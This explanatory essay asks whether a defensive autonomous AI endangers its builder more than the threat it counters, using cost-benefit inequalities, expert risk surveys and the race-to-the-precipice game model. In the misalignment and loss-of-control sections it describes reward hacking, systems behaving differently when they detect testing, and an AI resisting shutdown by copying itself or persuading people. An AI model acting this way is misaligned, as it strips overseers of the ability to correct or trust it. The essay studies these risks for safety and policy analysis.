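# Whether a defensive autonomous AI endangers its builder more than the threat it counters

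## What a defensive autonomous AI is and how it could harm its builder

A defensive autonomous AI is a system that a state, company or coalition builds to counter the AI of a rival or an attacker. It pursues goals over many steps without a human approving each one. Builders want such systems because AI attacks may be too fast or too numerous for people to answer one by one. But the system may escape its builder's control, and haste makes that more likely. Writers on international relations, game theory and AI safety have therefore asked whether the defence could endanger its builder more than the threat does.

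Suppose a government learns that within a year a rival will have an autonomous AI able to break into its power grid and military networks. Its own engineers can build a defensive AI in eighteen months with full testing, or in nine if they skip most of the tests. Waiting for the full tests would leave the country exposed to attack for six months, but skipping them would mean giving an AI whose behaviour nobody has properly examined free access to the government's own networks.

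The case is invented, but officials already argue along these lines. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the secretary, listed test and evaluation alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and ordered a monthly board with authority to waive any non-statutory requirement. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk and no definition of alignment. The department is more careful about weapons against drones. According to a release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approving officials must treat delay as an operational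 risk and reuse relevant data from earlier tests. They may give interim approval only where testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

### What the term covers

A defensive autonomous AI acts without a person's approval and chooses its own intermediate steps. If told to keep intruders out, it may search logs, rewrite code, shut down machines and write new tools, in an order that nobody specified. By contrast, a program that ranks alarms for a security analyst or proposes a target to an officer only advises a person, who makes the decision. A firewall rule that blocks an address after ten failed logins acts without approval, but it does one thing under one condition, and its makers can list in advance everything it will do.

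Real systems often fall between advisory tools and autonomous agents. An advisory tool effectively becomes an agent once its user approves every proposal without reading it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, avoid this problem by counting any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether one would call it a tool, an agent or a society of machines. The problem is harder for armed forces to avoid because their rules depend on the boundary, and according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

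Offensive and defensive systems differ in what their builders want them for, but not necessarily in what they can do. Take an agent that protects a ministry by finding flaws in its software before attackers do. To prove that a flaw is real, the agent writes code that exploits it, and anyone who changes the target address can use that code to attack another network running the same software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about AI in general in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: it could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent means of undermining it. The Pentagon does not separate the two purposes in its organisation either. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports on a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". A rival watching such a programme can see what the system is able to do but has to guess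 what it is for. If the system goes wrong, its builder's peaceful intentions do not limit the damage it can do.

### Three sizes of case

The smallest type of defensive autonomous AI is a cyber-defence agent that a company or ministry runs on its own network. It needs wide access because it must be able to isolate any machine, so an error can take down the services it is meant to protect.

Autonomous military systems are another kind of defensive AI, and their errors can kill the builder's own soldiers or widen a war. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported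 on 2 December that the project's leaders had set dates for the next steps. The Army wants autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires" in service by fiscal year 2028. Hegseth's January strategy also includes an "Agent Network", a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has gathered some evidence on how carefully the Pentagon's teams prepare for such errors. It questioned ten officials, each working on one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously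 in the field. The answers point to gaps, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps under the department's guidelines for responsible AI.

The largest case is a project to build artificial superintelligence to deter a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of such a project expect it to bring a decisive military advantage, meaning the ability to defeat any rival, including by disabling its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman observe that this advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since gradual improvement would give other states time to keep up. No superintelligence exists, and some dispute that it would bring this advantage.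 The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a deterrent of this kind. On 4 October 2026 President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to assess risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role (VOA, *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*). Days later China's leadership issued guidelines that call for both emergency-response systems to keep AI controllable and faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions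 that some may read this warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes far more bottles than anyone will buy, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens without any malfunction or hostility in the factory. The owner wants profit but specifies output, and the difference does not show until the market is full.

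If a builder scores a defensive agent by the number of successful intrusions, with fewer counting as better, the agent can earn a perfect score by disconnecting every user. Developers usually don't write the goal down as a rule. In reinforcement learning, a central method of training, the system tries out actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that score well. Rendall and colleagues describe the reward as a proxy for what people want, and note that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Their evidence includes the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also raise a less visible problem. Training rewards behaviour regardless of the goal behind it, so systems with many different goals can behave equally well in training and then act differently in use.

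Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. So even the eighteen-month programme of tests in the opening example would not give the government certainty, and it would learn even less from the nine-month one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Misalignment alone does not cause it. The owner in Wiener's example could have switched off the machines had he looked into the warehouse in time. Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. Defence against AI pushes builders towards such machines, because an agent that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.

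Almost any aim also gives a very capable AI system a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the aim once it is off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They do not claim to know how likely this is, and they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

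Critch and Krueger call an AI system powerful enough to transform the Earth unstoppably "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive its deployment. A wider definition that includes lesser harms suits a builder's decision better, since a state can lose its power grid or a war without humanity coming close to extinction.

### How the builder comes to harm

The system may act against its builder's instructions, for the reasons just described. An opponent may also steal it or turn it against its builder. Critch and Krueger list hackers who obtain the code, and a military or terrorist group that takes it by force. An opponent could also manipulate the system without stealing it, and Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that current frontier systems are open to manipulation. Finally, the project may provoke a rival to attack before the system is ready. Katzke and Futerman argue that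 a state which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a superintelligence has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They don't rule out an attack, however, especially if one power could see the other's AI improving very quickly.

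These routes can overlap. Critch and Krueger's list of unauthorised releases includes an AI system that acquires its own deployment as a goal and escapes without anyone's help. The routes also don't cover every harm. Katzke and Futerman fear that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its controllers enough power at home to end liberal democracy, which would harm the builder's citizens more than its government.

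A weapon that pursues its own goals is a new hazard for governments, which have long experience of theft and provocation in arms programmes. Haste also increases this risk most directly, because a hurried builder skips the tests that might have revealed the fault. Whether a defensive AI endangers its builder more than the threat it counters therefore depends mostly on the risk that it will act against its instructions.

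### Races, payoffs and equilibria

A race is a competition in which finishing first brings an advantage and precautions such as testing slow down whoever takes them. Game theorists describe such a situation by its payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for a competitor, counting all gains and harms. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose between full and reduced tests, and *c* is the harm a state expects from its own system if it reduces the tests. The table gives the builder's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

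| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Builder tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Builder cuts tests | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

When *c* is 0.5, a state that cuts tests gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 1.5 instead of 0 if its rival cuts them. Both states therefore cut tests, and each gets 1.5. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each state would get 3 if both tested.

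When *c* is 1.5, cutting yields 2.5 against a rival that tests, which is worse than the 3 from testing, but it yields 0.5 against a rival that cuts, which is still better than the 0 from testing. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both states test and one where both cut, and the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. Once *c* exceeds 2, testing is better whatever the rival does.

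A government that estimates *c* at 0.5 when it is really 1.5 will thus cut its tests even though its rival would have been willing to test, and will end up worse off. The table counts only a state's own system's failures against it, which is an important oversimplification because an escaped AI might harm both states.

### Where the question came from

People worried about losing control of AI before they worried about a race to build it. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman combined the two worries in an Oxford report, *Racing to the Precipice*, which formally modeled teams that give up safety for speed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership, along with the idea that whoever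 built superintelligence first might gain lasting dominance over everyone else.

Ten years later the argument reached American policy. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance" over those without it, and urged the United States to stay ahead. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match capable people at most cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman published their reply in December.

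The White House has since made the comparison with the atomic bomb official by linking its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The mission is a programme of AI for science, and Hegseth's strategy includes plans to use its computing platform too. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), the historian Adam Tooze objects that the comparison is too reassuring because it gives a cleaned-up picture of the present danger. A government programme produced the bomb, whereas private companies developed the AI that governments now want for their defence, following the same technical and commercial logic that produced search engines and advertising algorithms.

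## How to compare the builder's own risk with the threat

A builder faces two possible losses: its own system may escape control, or the threat that worries it may come true. Since each has a probability and a size, an inequality can compare them. Building is the greater danger when

*p* × *L* > *r* × *T*

Here *p* is the probability that the builder's system escapes control, *L* is the loss if it does, *r* is how much building the system reduces the probability of the threat, and *T* is the loss if the threat occurs.

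In an invented example, a ministry is considering an autonomous agent to defend its network. It expects a 2% chance each year that the agent will escape its control and disable the network, at a cost of $10 million. It also expects the agent to cut the annual chance of a $5 million break-in from 30% to 20%. On average, the agent's own risk costs $200,000 a year and the reduction in break-ins saves $500,000, so the ministry should install it. If the agent cut the chance of a break-in only to 27%, it would save $150,000 a year, which is less than the $200,000 its own risk costs.

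Only the part of a threat that the agent would remove counts in favour of building it. Break-ins cost the ministry $1.5 million a year in total. An official who compared that total with the agent's $200,000 would install the agent in both cases, which would be a mistake in the second.

### What goes into each term

The probability *p* needs a time period, because the longer a system runs, the more chances its builder has to lose control of it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, considers the case where this supervision is repeated at regular intervals and a single failure is permanent. The probability of keeping control then falls exponentially over time. A risk of 1% a month, for example, compounds to about 45% over five years. A builder can therefore lower its risk by running fewer dangerous trials as well as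 by making each one safer.

The losses *L* and *T* have to be measured in the same units, which is easy for a network outage and very hard for a lost war. In the race-to-the-precipice model, *T* is a fraction of *L*, and that fraction is called enmity. A builder that also fears theft of its system or an attack on its data centres should add the expected losses from these to the left-hand side.

The reduction *r* is probably the hardest term to estimate, because the rival may go ahead regardless or the defence may arrive too late. *r* could even be negative, because spies might carry a project's research to the rival and help it, as Katzke and Futerman point out. *r* also depends on what else the builder could do. If the ministry could get break-ins down to 22% by patching its software, only two percentage points of the reduction are due to the agent.

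The value of *r* also changes over time. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but by early 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a March 1945 memo by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. He and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but that the work had to go ahead anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

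### The 10% and 20% example

Katzke and Futerman imagine the United States on the verge of developing superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control of its system or gain a decisive military advantage, outcomes the U.S. government considers equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will therefore build the system, even though this endangers humanity.

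This conclusion holds only if the American project removes the entire 20%. Katzke and Futerman use the example only to show how a self-interested state might reason, and they do not vary the numbers. The calculations in the rest of this passage are not theirs.

Suppose that building the AI carries a 10% risk of disaster, that it reduces the threat from 20% to *t*, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.9 × (1 − *t*). Building breaks even when 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *t*) = 0.20, which gives a *t* of about 11.1%. So the project has to remove nearly nine of the twenty percentage points, a little under half of the threat, before it makes the country any safer. Simply adding the two risks would put the requirement at ten points, because the sum counts twice the cases in which both disasters happen.

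The assumption of equal losses matters just as much. Suppose the American project removes the whole threat, but China's success would have meant only subjection, while an escaped American system would mean extinction. Restraint is then the better choice if extinction is more than twice as bad as subjection. China might also lose control of its system. With the same 10% failure rate, its project would bring a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of subjection, and restraint would be better only if extinction were more than 2.25 times as bad as subjection. If China had a 50% chance of losing control, the American project would be the safer choice no matter how much worse extinction is than subjection.

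The table sets a loss from subjection at 1 and, in the last three rows, a loss from extinction at 3.

| Assumptions | Expected loss if the US builds | Expected loss if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses, building removes the threat | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equal losses, building cuts the threat to 15% | 0.235 | 0.20 |
| Extinction worse, building removes the threat, China would keep control | 0.30 | 0.20 |
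| The same, but China has a 10% chance of losing control | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| The same, but China has a 50% chance of losing control | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The comparison therefore depends heavily on how careless the builder thinks its rival is. Each government can think the other is careless, which gives both a reason to build first. The example also treats China's behaviour as fixed. If China would hold back as long as the United States did, the two countries are in a trust dilemma, and the United States is partly responsible for the 20%.

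### Absolute risk, added risk and risk to everyone

A project's absolute risk is the probability that its own system causes a disaster. Its added risk is the change it makes to the total probability of disaster. If a rival is already running a project with a 10% risk and will continue regardless, a second, independent project with the same absolute risk raises the total from 10% to 19%, an added risk of nine points. Added risk is the right figure for deciding whether to build, because it is the only part of the total that the builder can change.

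But this reasoning becomes dangerous when many builders use it. Ten projects of the same kind would together make a disaster about 65% likely, even though the tenth would add less than four percentage points. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and that if several powers did this, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

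The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If both projects use the same training methods, their systems may fail for the same reasons, and the second project adds less than nine points. It adds more than nine if fear of it makes the first project's developers hurry.

The comparison also requires choosing whose losses to count. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of such a disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet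 on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints parts of her 1959 article.

To apply that cut-off, Compton would have had to consider extinction about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule, if he thought a German bomb was 10% likely and an American one was sure to remove the danger. But it is doubtful that he ever applied it. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. The remark about the Nazis is better evidence of how Compton ranked the two outcomes than of how the project made its decisions.

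Groves saw less conflict between his country's interests and humanity's. Compton asked him whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Byers reports that Groves put mankind first, but challenged Compton to name an agency that could do more for it than the United States. An official who thinks this way will count a national defeat as a loss for everyone.

Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, argued that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state's survival. He therefore saw states' failure to remove such threats as a problem for realism, the theory that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept his premise but not his conclusion. Removing a threat to humanity may expose a state to a more likely threat to its own survival, as it does for the United States in their example. For a state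 that cares only about its own survival, conquest and human extinction are equally bad, so it will choose whichever is less likely.

In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, Sears sought to explain how states behave by comparing efforts to control atomic energy in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–72, and AI since 2014. He argued that great powers can agree to protect humanity when they regard a danger as one to humankind, but that when they regard it as a matter of national security, they fear their rivals more than the common threat. He thought that the balance of power, domestic interests and leaders' beliefs determined which view prevailed. His cases suggest that governments will not adopt Compton's ranking merely because it is logical, though three cases, one still unfolding, cannot establish a general law. In *Existential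 Security* (2020), Sears had proposed making the survival of humanity the object of security policy.

### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates come from a survey that, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

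The December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey produced a median risk estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories"). Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a survey from the same month with the same median, in which a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

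Some current and former researchers at the leading laboratories give higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a date. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but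 saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These people chose to speak out, so their figures cannot be treated as representative of their colleagues' views. Irving's figure comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Selection can make a large difference. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median, although the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

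The estimates also concern different events. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, among those who think people would lose control of a superintelligence by default. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he thinks it is not unreasonable to put the chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, at 10%. These views are consistent because superintelligence may not arrive by then and people might survive losing control of it.

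*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers dangers on both sides of the comparison. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, where participants answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. These included dangerous AI capabilities, which a builder's own system might have, and weapons and cyberattacks, which a builder might fear from others. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

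Researchers' expectations may also depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff may know more about what is coming, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs there.

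*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers nonetheless want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The survey answers can support either decision. Suppose again that the rival threat is 20% and the losses are equal, and that building would halve the threat. Building then reduces the expected loss only if the builder's own risk is below about 11.1%. The December 2024 survey's median of 10% supports building, while its mean of 18% supports not building. A government that gave every respondent equal weight should use the mean, since expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Even if building removed the whole threat, a builder who agreed with the most worried quarter of respondents would not build, while one who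 agreed with the most optimistic quarter would.

The surveys cover what AI as a whole will do to humanity, whoever builds it, so the answers also include the risk from rivals' systems and don't measure *p*. None of the figures is an estimate of *r*.

Bethe and his colleagues had a much easier problem because they had equations to determine whether one physical process could sustain itself. A 1946 report showed that an explosion would lose energy to radiation faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it. Nobody has equations like these for an AI system's goals. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* suggests estimating the probability of losing control, which it calls the Compton constant, from measurements of how well AI systems supervise stronger ones. For superintelligence, this would mean extrapolating from existing systems.

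One response to a danger that nobody can measure is to set it aside. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond present understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Given the stakes, they think even someone who considers the danger probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it.

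Loss of control is hard to measure and could be deadly, which is a good reason to take it seriously but does not show that a builder should hold back. The risk from a rival's superintelligence is just as hard to measure and could be just as deadly, so an advocate of building can also appeal to caution. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome doesn't settle the matter, because either system might cause human extinction.

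A builder can work out its break-even point in advance and say what evidence would change its mind, as Compton did in Buck's account. The Department of War's January memorandum ranks delay as the greater risk without giving a break-even point or saying what evidence would change that ranking. A builder should also ask which losses it could recover from. A ministry can restore a crashed network, and countries have regained their freedom after conquest, but extinction is irreversible. This difference favours restraint unless a rival could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable. The longer such rule would last, the closer *T* comes to *L*.

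Often the builder must also decide how fast to build. The government in the opening example could have its defensive AI in nine months with few tests or in eighteen with full testing. Suppose that full testing would lower the chance of an escape from 10% to 4%, and that nine more months without the defense would raise the chance of a successful attack by five points. If an escape and an attack would cause equal losses, the tests are worth the delay, though only just. To decide, the government needs to estimate these two differences rather than the full size of either danger. It would also learn more about its own system from testing while it can still change its mind.

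## The race-to-the-precipice model

The comparison so far has mostly treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. But a builder that skips tests gives its rival a reason to skip some too, which increases the risk for both. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out where this process stops. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on the paper.

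### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Bova, Müller and Harack interpret capability as how fast a team could develop AI with its talent and money if it took no precautions (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

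A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins. At 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1, equally bad.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2, so A wins and the risk of disaster is 20%. But B could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.6. A could then retake the lead by going slightly below 0.8, and B could answer with another small cut. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which every team keeps lowering its safety level slightly until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team gains from a further cut.

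Capability and safety share one scale. One unit of capability is the speed a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety delayed a team by nine months, a capability lead of 0.1 would equal about four weeks.

Real precautions do not always slow a team down. A test that catches a crash early saves time, and a team will run it whatever its rivals do. Some customers also avoid products with a bad safety record. Where precautions put a team at less of a disadvantage than the model assumes, the risk is lower. For instance, if complete safety slowed a team half as much, a team with a given lead could adopt twice as much safety without falling behind.

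### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage over the second-best team. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Its payoff would then be almost *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the loser. The second team therefore undercuts the leader whenever

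*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

This simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

The second team loses, but it limits how safe the leader can be. In equilibrium, it sets its safety level at *D*/*e* − *D*, just low enough that the leader would lose the race by adding any more precautions. When *e* is 1, the second team takes no precautions. At lower enmity, it could threaten to cut its precautions further, but carrying out the threat would leave it worse off than losing.

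The table gives the resulting probability of disaster, which is 1 − *D*/*e*.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The leader in this table would choose complete safety if it had no competitor, and it gives up only as much safety as it must to stay in front. If it has no lead, it takes no precautions whenever enmity is above zero.

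The percentages are high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose such an AI would cause one 20% of the time, and that precautions reduce this risk in proportion. This variation is not theirs, but it can be solved by the same reasoning. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team now prefers an 80% chance of its own success to a rival's success, which it values half as much, so it drops all its precautions. A leader with an advantage of 0.1 can then take only a tenth of the full precautions and still be sure of winning, half as many as in the original model. The risk is 18%, down from 80%. It is also 18% at an enmity of 1, and enmity would have to fall below about 0.024 before the leader could take more precautions. So if the technology is less dangerous than the model assumes, the risk is much smaller, but teams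 take fewer precautions and goodwill between them makes less difference.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. This assumption fits an escaped superintelligence better than a cyber-defence agent that crashes its owner's network. If a disaster harmed only the team that caused it and left the other team as well off as if it had won, the second team would have less reason to cut corners, since it could wait for the leader to fail. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.55, and the risk would be 45% instead of 90%.

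Finally, each team in the model chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch each other and raise or lower their precautions, so a leader can offer to slow down for as long as its rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every date and may pause. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Letting teams choose repeatedly can therefore lower the risk, but only if each expects the other to hold back.

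### Three levels of information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In their no-information case, a team does not know even its own capability. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew roughly what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that its AI becomes slightly more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the team multiplies that cost by 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

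*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*

and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

In the private-information case, a team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A stronger team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from an unsafe AI and takes more precautions. Balancing gain and loss as before gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

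Armstrong and colleagues find the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table gives their formulas. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
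| Everyone's capability | *D*/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise this plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

When µ is 2, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice the cost of complete safety. The formulas then give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
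| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

In every row of the table, the risk rises as teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues considered this their most surprising result. This happens because private and public information lead different teams to cut corners.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 each know only their own capability, both realise they are strong, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the risk is 5%. If they learn each other's capabilities, they see that they are almost level, and the risk rises to 90%. The effect is reversed for capabilities of 1.1 and 0.1. With private information, the stronger team fears a close rival and accepts a 45% risk. Once it learns that its rival is far behind, it can choose complete safety.

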